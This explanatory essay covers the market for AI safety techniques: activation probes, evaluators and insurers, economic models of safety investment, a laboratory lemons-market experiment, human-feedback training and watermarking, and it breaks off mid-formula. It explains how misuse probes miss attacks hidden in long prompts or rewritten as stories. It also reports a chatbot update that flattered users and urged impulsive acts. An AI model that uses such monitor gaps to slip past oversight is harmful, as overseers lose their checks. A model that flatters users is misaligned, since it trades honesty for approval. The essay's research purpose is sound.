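# Market demand for AI safety techniques and the intermediaries between researchers and buyers

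## Who would buy AI safety techniques, and who stands between them and the researchers

AI safety techniques are methods that make an AI system less likely to cause harm, or that make harmful behaviour easier to detect. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 1,178 safety and reliability papers among the 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities wrote between January 2020 and March 2025. A published method protects people only once a company builds it into a running system, pays for it, and acts on what it finds. Market demand for safety techniques is the willingness of companies and other organisations to do that. Intermediaries are organisations between the researchers and these buyers that turn safety research into something a buyer can use, check or require.

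### From a paper to a live system

Activation probes took about ten years to move from research into a commercial product. As a language model produces an answer, it converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to compute a score, such as how likely it is that a user wants help with a cyberattack. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the simplest kind in 2016 as a way to find out what information sits where inside a network. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work at Google DeepMind had informed the use of probes against cyber misuse in live versions of Gemini, Google's main language model.

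Probes appeal to companies because they are cheap. A company can also monitor its model with a second language model that reads every conversation, but this may double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses numbers that the first model has already computed, and Kramár and colleagues put its cost at less than a ten-thousandth of a language-model monitor's.

The original design failed badly on long prompts, though. It averages its score over every token, so a hundred-token request for an attack inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code makes up one nine-thousandth of the average. When the researchers hid attacks in long prompts full of code, the averaging probe missed 99.13% of them. They then built a probe that slides a ten-token window along the prompt and keeps the highest score, and it missed 3.03%. That probe was still not a product, and a separate group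 at Google put probes into production. The paper has seven authors, and its acknowledgements list fifteen people for the production work.

Google had those people on its payroll. Elsewhere a technique can stall because nobody turns it into a product. Research software for studying activations runs one experiment at a time, while the engines that serve paying users combine tokens from many people's requests into a single calculation and change the mix at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) calls this a tooling gap and offers an open-source library to fill it, with about 10,800 lines of code and 13,600 lines of tests. One trap is that in vLLM, one of these serving engines, the obvious way to capture activations from Llama-family models returns different numbers from those researchers usually train probes on. The library includes no trained probes, so users have to supply their own.

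In other cases, the product exists but nobody can check that it works. Researchers often grade monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. A perfect monitor gets 1. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a monitor can reach 0.998 without identifying malicious content, since it may have learned a shortcut that happens to separate the two sets of examples. Measured performance can also depend heavily on the choice of test. One version of Google's probe missed 3% of attacks in long prompts but 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would badly overrate the product.

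Even if the tests are good, there may be nobody who requires the technique. On *Frontier Safety*, the page that presents its framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models (version 3.1, April 2026), Google DeepMind commits to involving outside parties "where required or appropriate". If no law requires their involvement, the company decides what is appropriate.

Someone also has to budget for running the probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the developer Reflection AI (2026), lists three problems that keep companies from adopting probes widely: running cost, accuracy, and the difficulty of telling where in a conversation the harm occurs. The team reduced the slowdown in output to 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, provided that the probe had an extra graphics processor to run on. That slowdown is small, but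 a manager has to decide to use the processor for monitoring instead of serving customers.

### What each buyer gains

For some techniques, developers (the companies that train models) are almost the only possible customers. A probe, for example, needs access to a model's activations, which a business doesn't get when it uses the model through the developer's interface. Safety techniques benefit developers largely by allowing them to release a product at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, records that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

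Deployers, the organisations that use someone else's model in their own work or products, want the system to do its job without exposing them to losses they cannot estimate. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, describe this uncertainty as a major barrier to adoption by large firms, and report that AI suppliers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover the customer's losses, to keep up sales. An indemnity can replace safety evidence, because a customer who knows the supplier will pay has less reason to ask how the system behaves.

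Governments buy AI for their own use and can set conditions when they do. Tomei and colleagues point out that the US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, is large enough for its purchasing rules to change what suppliers make. Governments also answer, at least in principle, to people who might be hurt by an AI system they never bought or used.

An insurer gains if its policyholders have fewer accidents, and it needs evidence about their AI systems to set premiums. Many insurers, however, are now excluding AI from their policies. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally, who says insurers are removing AI from their policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the issue, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI systems. But John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh,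 also warns that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Exclusions could raise or lower demand for safety techniques. An insurer that excludes AI has no use for evidence about it, but a company left without cover may look for a specialist policy, and the specialist will want to see test results.

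Investors mostly want to avoid sudden, very large losses. Tomei and colleagues give the example of BP, whose market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP also paid $65 billion in clean-up costs and legal settlements.

These buyers also pay for different things. A bank that wants an AI agent to send payments can buy a tool, such as a monitor that flags odd transfers. It can also buy assurance, meaning evidence that the agent or the monitor works as its maker claims. The bank relies on either one only when it lets the agent send money that a clerk would otherwise have had to approve. Sales figures don't show whether a customer has done this. In Khatri's library, the operator chooses in a few lines of a settings file whether a probe can stop a response or only record a score, and what happens if the probe doesn't answer in time. Khatri recommends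 blocking the response wherever unchecked output would be worse than a truncated answer. An operator who follows that advice is relying on the probe, while one who only records the scores may never look at them.

### The jobs in between

Applied builders turn a research method into a working product. Khatri's company, Wrynx, does this for probes, and Google's production team did so in-house. Evaluators are outside bodies that test a model or examine a developer's practices. An evaluation is an audit if it uses non-public information to check the developer's safety claims and practices against stated criteria. Standards bodies write those criteria. Insurers are intermediaries as well as buyers, because an insurer that charges less to firms with a certain safeguard, or refuses to cover firms without it, in effect sets a private rule.

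The jobs depend on each other. Without a criterion, an evaluator can report that a monitor caught 94% of test attacks but cannot tell a hospital whether that is enough. A criterion is also of little use to the hospital if no product on sale can meet it.

Researchers don't do all this themselves partly because their colleagues admire other work. Ryan Kidd argues in *AI Safety Undervalues Founders* that the communities around AI safety reward original technical contributions more than building companies and shipping products. Grant-makers and conferences reinforce this by rewarding papers with money and prestige. A change of culture would help, but researchers still would not be credible judges of their own inventions, so buyers would need test results from someone who did not design the method and does not profit from its sale.

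Advocates press for safety rules, and those rules have to refer to something specific. If a legislature orders hospitals to install "adequate monitoring", they have to guess what to install, how to test it and what counts as a pass. Landes and Mawby (2026) argue in *AI Safety Needs Startups*, as part of their case for safety companies, that governments can mandate safety once companies can buy it. The rule can also come first, since a distant deadline can lead someone to build the missing product.

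### Three reasons why buyers may underpay

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price does not reflect it. For example, a developer might sell access to an image generator to a customer who uses it to make a fake sexual picture of a colleague. The colleague took no part in the sale but suffers most of the harm. Neither the developer nor the customer saves money by preventing it, unless a court or regulator intervenes.

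Information asymmetry means that the seller knows the quality of a product and the buyer does not. Two firms might offer customer-service assistants at the same price and with the same benchmark score, though only one spent six months testing how its assistant behaves when customers lie to it. The buyer cannot see that testing and will not pay extra for it, so the careful firm has less reason to do it again. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes AI suppliers as free to highlight favourable benchmarks while under-reporting limitations and safety risks. It also cites experiments in which quality earned a sizeable premium once a credible third party had vouched for it, and an evaluator's income depends on that premium existing.

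The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance that comes with making a model safer. Anthropic's first set of classifiers for blocking dangerous requests to its model Claude made it refuse more harmless questions, and cost considerably more to run than the next version. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the newer version screens all traffic with a probe that needs little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which adds about 1% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the new system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a live trial, compared with 0.38% in a report on the earlier one.

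Small differences in the tax can decide whether a developer adopts a technique. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers a developer that accommodates safety-minded staff up to some cost threshold and, within that limit, picks the measures that cut the most risk per unit of cost. If developers behave like this, halving the cost of one measure makes room for another, and they will reject any measure that would take the total over the threshold, however good it is.

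### Can markets correct the price?

Bengio and colleagues list market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. Competition also discourages caution, because a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. Governments that treat AI as a strategic contest are similarly tempted to put speed first. Lawsuits could make whoever caused the harm pay for it, but victims may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, and the developer, application builder, deployer and user can each blame the others. When their report came out in February 2026, most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

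Tomei and colleagues also call AI risk a market failure, but they are more hopeful about repairing it from within. They stress measurement: firms cannot tell how much risk they are taking on, so they cannot price it. Their formula for the risk-adjusted value (RAV) of an AI investment is

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is its standard deviation (how widely the possible outcomes spread around the expected return), and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. Two projects might each have an expected return of $10 million, but the first has a standard deviation of $8 million and the second, because of better testing, has one of $4 million. If λ is 0.5, the first is worth $6 million to the investor and the second $8 million, so the better testing is worth $2 million even though it doesn't raise the expected return.

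They expect four mechanisms to make firms act on differences of this kind, and offer a precedent for each. When insurance premiums rose, owners of commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas put on new roofs. The precedent for auditing is the video-call company Zoom, which hired two security firms after the pandemic drew attention to its weak encryption, and then introduced end-to-end encryption. For procurement, the rules by which large customers choose suppliers, it is NASA's demands on its Apollo contractors. For due diligence, the checks investors make before committing money, it is the pressure BP's shareholders applied after the oil spill. All four mechanisms depend on comparable information, so the paper proposes standard disclosures, including how much computing power a developer spends on safety work each quarter.

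These precedents are less encouraging than they look. Zoom's customers were worried about their own calls, and BP's shareholders had already lost their own money. Property insurers know a lot about storms and can spread their risk over many places. AI insurers know much less about the risks they cover, and Tomei and colleagues concede that when many industries depend on the same few models, one fault could cause failures across all of them.

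The formula has the same gap. As the paper acknowledges, E(X) counts private returns and leaves out harm to others unless someone deliberately adds it. In an extension of the formula, λ changes with the degree of information asymmetry. It can rise, which makes investors who know less more careful, but it can also fall, which leads them to take bigger risks. Tomei and colleagues think the latter is roughly what happens during a wave of enthusiasm for AI, and they do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

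Standard disclosures would reduce the information asymmetry. They would do much less about the externality, since a customer who learns how often an image generator produces fake pictures of strangers still does not have to compensate the strangers. Liability insurance could put a price on that harm, but only to the extent that the law makes the policyholder pay for it, and Bengio and colleagues report that it is still unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

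## What a market model and a laboratory experiment predict

A company may underpay for safety even when it can see exactly how safe a product is. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when this happens, using a mathematical model of one developer (the "provider") and several competing firms that use its language model. One example is travel agencies with chatbots. When a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses some reputation or pays a penalty, so it has a reason to want a safer model. The provider bears none of this loss directly, so it gains from safety only if the agencies will pay more for a safer model.

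### Four decisions, solved backwards

The companies make their decisions in a fixed order:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting extra training data.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with data of its own.
4. The firms compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

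Every company looks ahead to what the others will do later, so Tsoy solves the last stage first and works back.

The more a firm sells, the more text its model produces and the more accidents it can cause. The firm's cost per unit sold, leaving aside the fee, is

c = a + b / (n_eff)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of any accidents that training cannot prevent. The fraction is the extra accident cost from imperfect training, where n_eff is the effective amount of safety data, b sets how much a shortage of data adds to the cost, and β sets how quickly accidents decline as data accumulates. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost. The formula's shape comes from neural scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows.

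Effective investment combines the work of both companies:

n_eff = k + n^ρ

The firm invests k and the provider invests n, where n starts at 1 to represent the safety the model already has. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data transfers to the firm's particular business. If ρ is 0.5, then 100 units from the provider do as much for a travel agency as 10 units of its own. Unlike an agency's own units, though, the provider's units help every agency at once.

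In the third stage, each firm invests

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the firm's cost for a unit of safety data, and A is the amount of profit it loses when its cost per unit sold rises by 1. Firms with larger sales have a larger A. The level k_m is the point beyond which another unit of data would cost the firm more than it saves. The firm tops the model up to k_m, and adds nothing if the provider has already gone that far.

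In the bargaining stage, the firm and the provider compare what each would earn with and without a deal, taking all the other firms' deals as given. The fee covers the cost of running the model and gives the provider a share φ of the gain. This share is the provider's bargaining power. Looking ahead to it, the provider invests

n* = max(1, min(n_b, n_s))

If firms pay a flat subscription on top of running costs, the two candidates are

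n_s = (mφρλ/λ_p)^(1/(1−ρ)) and n_b = (mφρβbA/λ_p)^(1/(1+ρβ))

where m is the number of firms and λ_p is the provider's cost per unit of data. As long as firms are still topping up, the provider's data only saves them from buying their own, and n_s is the right answer. Once the provider has done so much that firms add nothing, further data reduces accidents directly, and n_b is the right answer. The formula picks the smaller of the two because that is always the one that fits the situation.

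### Five travel agencies

Suppose five agencies use the same model, with β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5. A unit of safety data costs everyone 1, and k_m is 10. Then n_s is (5 × 0.5 × 0.5)², or about 1.56, and n_b is 25, so the provider invests 1.56. That investment is worth 1.25 units to each agency, which adds 8.75 of its own.

If the provider received the whole benefit of its work, φ would drop out of the formula and the provider would invest (5 × 0.5)², or 6.25. Each agency would then need to add only 7.5. Safety would be 10 in either case, but total spending would be lower. The provider pays only for units above its starting point of 1, so the companies would together spend 5.25 + 5 × 7.5, or 42.75, instead of 0.56 + 5 × 8.75, or about 44.3.

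The provider limits its spending because it has to spend the money before it negotiates, and each agency then pays it only half of what the agency saves. Raising its spending from 1.56 to 6.25 would cost the provider 4.69 and bring in only 3.13 more in fees. The agencies would together gain 3.13 after fees, more than enough to cover the provider's loss of 1.56, but each bargains alone. An association that negotiated for all five could solve the problem, so an intermediary could be useful without doing any testing.

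In this example the provider invests a quarter of the ideal amount, but the waste is less than 4% of total spending because the agencies make up the difference. If the provider charged a fee per token, it would invest only 1.15 units, because the fee raises an agency's cost of serving each customer and leaves less profit to share. A provider with more agencies would invest more. With 40 agencies and k_m still at 10, it would invest 100 units and the agencies would add nothing. Tsoy argues that competition between providers would lower the fees but leave these investment levels unchanged, provided that switching is difficult for the firms.

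### What competition adds

The agencies invest more than would suit them as a group. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. It counts those customers as a gain, but the five agencies together gain nothing when a customer moves from one to another. The safety level that would maximise the whole industry's profit has the same formula as k_m with a smaller A. The larger A divided by the smaller one is

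(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how willingly customers substitute one firm's product for another's. With five agencies and γ = 0.5, the ratio is 3.5/1.5, about 2.33. Because β is 1, k_m grows with the square root of A, so competition raises it by a factor of about 1.53. The agencies go to 10, though their joint profit would be highest at about 6.5.

Customers benefit from this. Tsoy also calculates "market welfare", the sum of consumers' gains from their purchases and the industry's profit. By that measure the best level is about 10.35, so the five agencies' level is slightly too low. With the same γ, eight or more agencies would set it too high.

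These results only seem to contradict the worry that competition makes developers less careful, because that worry is largely about the pressure to release early, and nobody in this model can gain by being first. The model also assumes that extra safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, so no agency can win customers by offering a less cautious one. Even in this model, with ten agencies instead of five, each would sell less, and k_m would fall from 10 to about 8.1.

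### How much risk a sensible company leaves in place

The accident formula has a forerunner in computer security. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. If the firm spends z, an attack succeeds with probability

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

where v is the probability without any extra spending, and α and β describe how productive the spending is. L is the potential loss, already multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. The firm should keep spending until another dollar saves less than a dollar, which gives

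z* = ((vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1) / α

For example, let L be $400,000, v = 1, β = 1 and α = 0.00001. The best amount to spend is $100,000, which halves the chance of a successful attack and still leaves the firm with an expected loss of $200,000. For this formula and one other, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. When β is 1, the maximum is 25%, as in this example.

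The same arithmetic shows how an externality can eliminate demand. Suppose nine-tenths of the loss falls on the people whose details are on the list. The firm's own L is then $40,000, and it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves it only 40 cents.

In the AI model, b plays this role. It includes only the accident costs that reach the firm through penalties or lost reputation. If a chatbot harms a stranger who cannot sue, and no customer hears about it, that harm adds nothing to b, and neither the firm nor the provider will pay to prevent it.

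### Standards, fines and subsidies

Tsoy considers several ways for a government to raise investment. The results below come from applying them to the five agencies. Total spending includes whatever the government contributes to safety work.

| Policy | Provider invests | Each agency adds | Safety level | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1.56 | 8.75 | 10 | 44.3 |
| Provider must invest at least 6.25 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 42.75 |
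| Finished chatbots must reach 12 | 1.56 | 10.75 | 12 | 54.3 |
| Fines double b | 1.56 | 12.9 | 14.1 | 65.0 |
| Government pays half the agencies' safety costs | 1 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 65.7 |
| Government pays half the provider's safety costs | 6.25 | 7.5 | 10 | 42.75 |

A minimum standard for the provider makes safety cheaper here without making the chatbots any safer, because the agencies reduce their own safety work by exactly as much as the provider contributes. Only a standard above 100 units would raise the chatbots' safety level above 10. A standard for the finished chatbots raises that level if it exceeds what the agencies would choose anyway, so a standard of 9 would change nothing. Going from 10 to 12 costs each agency 2 and saves it 1.67 in accident costs, so each deal is worth 0.33 less, and the provider shares that loss through a lower fee. If the standard is too strict, firms may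 stop using the model, or the provider may leave the market.

Fines influence the agencies but not the provider, because while agencies are topping up, the provider chooses n_s, which does not depend on b. Subsidising the agencies leads the provider to stop investing, since it can no longer charge much for saving them work that has become cheap. Subsidising the provider addresses the bargaining problem better. In the example, the provider keeps half the benefit of its work, so paying half its costs brings it to the ideal 6.25, at a cost to the government of about 2.6. Taxes on the companies could fund part of that.

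Courts can also shift the cost of accidents from the firms to the provider, but the provider then raises its fees to match, and everyone invests and earns the same as before. Adding new liability on top of the old gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also makes the whole product less profitable. Investment may therefore fall if training could not have prevented most of the accidents.

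*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models one general-purpose developer and one specialist that adapts its technology. It finds that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule would. In Tsoy's model, a weak rule that binds only deployers has no effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the other paper's simpler cost formula and its treatment of bargaining and competition. There is not yet data to show which set of assumptions is closer to the truth, but neither model gives legislators much reason to adopt such a rule. Laufer and colleagues also find that suitable standards on both companies can leave both better off, because the rule commits each of them to do its part.

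The results in the table assume perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines so large that nobody cheats. Accurate audits are a strong assumption, because a monitor's score can depend heavily on the choice of test. The model also assumes that the firms are alike and that none gains enough from AI to drive the others out of business.

Market welfare does not include the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix adds this harm, but doing so does not always raise the best level of safety. Safer chatbots are cheaper to run, so firms serve more people, and more people then suffer accidents that training cannot prevent.

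The model's formula describes modest, fairly frequent errors that decline smoothly as data accumulates, so it does not cover catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, arguing that decision-makers would not weigh a ruinous loss by its expected value alone. A travel agency's interest in avoiding bad legal advice is therefore weak evidence about whether a market would pay to keep an AI model from helping someone start a pandemic. The damage would be far larger than any company could repay, so companies would leave most of it out of their calculations.

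### When buyers cannot tell good from bad

The travel agencies know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate. If they did not know this (information asymmetry), the provider would invest nothing beyond its starting point of 1.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), showed that hidden quality can prevent all trade in a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car could then be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. But buyers cannot judge an individual car, so all cars sell at the same price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the owners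 of the better cars drop out, and the remaining cars are worth an average of $375 to their owners and about $563 to buyers. At every price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining the economics prize that Akerlof shared that year, called the article probably the most important single contribution in its field. One of the article's points applies directly to safety work. When buyers judge products by their average quality, a seller who improves a product raises that average a little and shares the benefit with every careless competitor.

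Insurance can fail in the same way. As premiums rise, people who expect to stay healthy drop out first, and the insurer has to charge the remaining customers more. Akerlof cites a 1956 American survey in which 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. An AI insurer has the same problem if companies know more than it does about how their systems fail, because the companies with the worst systems will be the most eager to buy.

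The article lists guarantees, brand names and licences as remedies that markets have developed. The indemnities that AI suppliers offer are a kind of guarantee. A developer's name works as a brand, since disappointed customers can refuse to buy its next model, but that threat is weak when failures are rare or hurt someone other than the customer. Certificates and outside audits reveal the hidden quality directly. Akerlof warns that private institutions that solve this problem are by nature large and can acquire harmful power, and his warning applies to certifiers and auditors.

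### An AI market in the laboratory

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people behave in such a market. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer the question themselves or give it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Earlier studies suggested that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence. The pool of systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and keep using it.

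The researchers varied the number of lemons (three, six or nine out of ten) and whether participants saw only the systems' names or also an accuracy score, which was high for all the good systems and a third of the lemons. Each of the six combinations had its own group of 50 people. A further group of 30 faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of the training data. With both scores, they could identify the good system with certainty.

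People who saw only names adjusted to the number of lemons, but not nearly enough. They overestimated the number when there were three lemons and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Thirty rounds of feedback barely changed their estimates. Across the groups that saw names and accuracy scores, participants handed over about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. With nine lemons, a system chosen at random gives the right answer less than a quarter of the time, so even 33% was far too much for anyone choosing blindly.

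The accuracy score led people to choose better systems, but not to use AI more often. With three lemons, it raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten decisions, a little more than one extra correct answer is worth. With six lemons the gain was 24 coins, and with nine it was 8, too small to distinguish from chance. Doubling the lemons from three to six lowered earnings by about 39 coins per ten decisions for people without scores, and the score recovered about 25 of those coins.

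The label moved business from bad systems to good ones without enlarging the market. This suggests that the makers of good systems, who gain from the shift, would be the ones to pay for a certificate. The experiment could not show how much they would pay, because prices were fixed and sellers could not leave. Good systems could therefore neither earn a premium nor disappear from the market as good cars do in Akerlof's model.

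Participants with full information could always find a system that was right 90% of the time, but they gave it only 57.7% of their decisions. Over the 30 decisions, they earned an average of 147 coins less than they would have by delegating everything, a loss of about 20%. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but did not test them. The group was small and a mistake cost only ten pence, so a company with millions at stake might well behave differently. Even so, a certifier should not assume that good evidence will bring in customers.

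### What a certificate is worth

A buyer who sees a certificate needs to know how often bad systems receive one. Suppose half the systems on sale are bad, and a test passes all the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 systems, 50 good and 20 bad ones pass, so a certified system is good with probability 50/70, or 71%. The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is

P(good, given a pass) = (1 − d)g / ((1 − d)g + df)

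where d is the share of systems that are bad, g is the share of good systems that pass and f is the share of bad systems that pass.

Buyers can rely more on a certificate from the same test when fewer systems in the market are bad. A certified system has a 96% chance of being good if a tenth of all systems are bad, but only a 22% chance if nine-tenths are. This partly explains why the accuracy score helped people so little when they faced nine lemons, because only one in four systems with a high score was good.

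A certificate can also be informative without leading to a sale. A hospital might gain $100,000 from a good system and lose $300,000 from a bad one. If a certified system has a 71% chance of being good, the hospital would lose about $14,000 on average by buying, so it doesn't buy. If a stricter test passes only 10% of bad systems, that chance rises to 91%, and the hospital can expect to gain about $64,000. Certifiers who want customers therefore have to measure and publish the share of bad systems that pass, f. If sellers can shop around for a test that they pass, f approaches 1 and the certificate becomes uninformative.

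Erlei and colleagues favour compulsory disclosure in a standard format for this reason. When nutrition labels were voluntary, for example, makers of healthier products used them, but makers of less healthy ones often did not. Compulsory scores cause problems too. Public report cards for American health care providers changed which providers patients chose, but they also gave providers a reason to avoid the sickest patients. Similarly, an AI developer whose certificate depends on a known set of test questions can train its model to do well on those questions and neglect everything else.

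The label in the experiment also reported accuracy, which is relatively easy to measure. Accuracy is an average over ordinary cases, and a tester who checks 1,000 loan decisions can measure it to within about two percentage points. Rare failures are much harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, a tester needs about 300,000 uses without a failure, and may have to start again when the developer updates the model. The tested uses must also resemble the ones that matter, which is hard to ensure when attackers look for cases the test left out.

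Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on context, unusual cases and hostile users, and that people might underestimate the risks even with full information. Participants in their experiment found out after every decision whether the AI had been right, but a company that installs a safeguard meant to stop its AI from helping with biological weapons may go years without learning whether it works.

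## What AI developers adopt unprompted: human-feedback training and text watermarking

A developer adopts a safety technique when the pressure to use it outweighs the trouble of using it. The pressure can come from the company's leaders, staff or customers, or from the public. A developer that doesn't use a working technique probably has one of three reasons. It may not care, and so ignore even easy measures. It may care somewhat but find the technique too inconvenient, perhaps because it requires unfamiliar software, more complicated procedures or skills the company lacks. Or the technique may make the product uncompetitive, in which case even strong pressure may fail.

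An applied builder can make a technique convenient to adopt by doing the awkward engineering, but that will not persuade a developer that doesn't care, or help if customers dislike what the technique does.

### Human feedback made a better product

Developers adopted training on human feedback because customers preferred the result. A language model fresh from its first round of training has only learned to predict the next piece of text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it may reply with more requests of the same kind, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a family of models that it had trained to follow instructions. The method had four steps:

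1. People write good answers to a sample of requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of requests, and people rank them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step is called reinforcement learning.

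The scores in step 3 have a precise meaning. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one a person prefers. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. A scorer trained on a few tens of thousands of human rankings can grade millions of answers without further human help.

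OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models with human feedback. Its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a supplied text. The extra training used less than 2% of the computing needed to train GPT-3.

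For human-feedback training, OpenAI had to recruit about 40 contractors, write instructions for them and check their work, a sort of job machine-learning researchers tend to avoid. But the technique produced a small model that people liked better than one more than a hundred times its size, and even a company that cared nothing about safety would have wanted that. The wide adoption of human feedback is therefore poor evidence that developers will pay for safety techniques that don't improve the product.

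### Training on approval produced flattery

The same commercial appeal can distort the method. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the usual term for pleasing the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the company began withdrawing the update.

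By then, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined many reward signals, such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe, and whether users liked it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.7 to 6.3. If that weight falls to 60% and the individual scores stay the same, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7.2 to 6.8, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

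OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model did well on the company's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed its testers' doubts against its users' approval and launched the model.

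The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt because of the behaviour it had seen, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results are good.

Customers did not pay for safety here, and at first they favored answers that lacked it. A person who enjoys a flattering answer presses the button at once, while the harm from quitting a job on bad advice appears months later and never reaches the training data. OpenAI accepted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The missing safeguard was not expensive. The company had research on the problem but had not made it part of the release process. Of the three explanations, inconvenience fits this case best, along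 with some inattention. The quick withdrawal suggests that OpenAI did care once the problem was visible.

### A watermark that users did not want

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with the right key detect that a particular model wrote a passage. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described one way to make such a pattern in a public lecture in November 2022.

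A language model doesn't choose its next token outright. It assigns a probability to each candidate, and the software then draws one at random. The watermark replaces the random draw with numbers that look random but follow from a secret key and the few tokens that came before. Each candidate i, with probability p_i, receives a number r_i between 0 and 1. The software picks the candidate with the largest value of

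r_i^(1/p_i)

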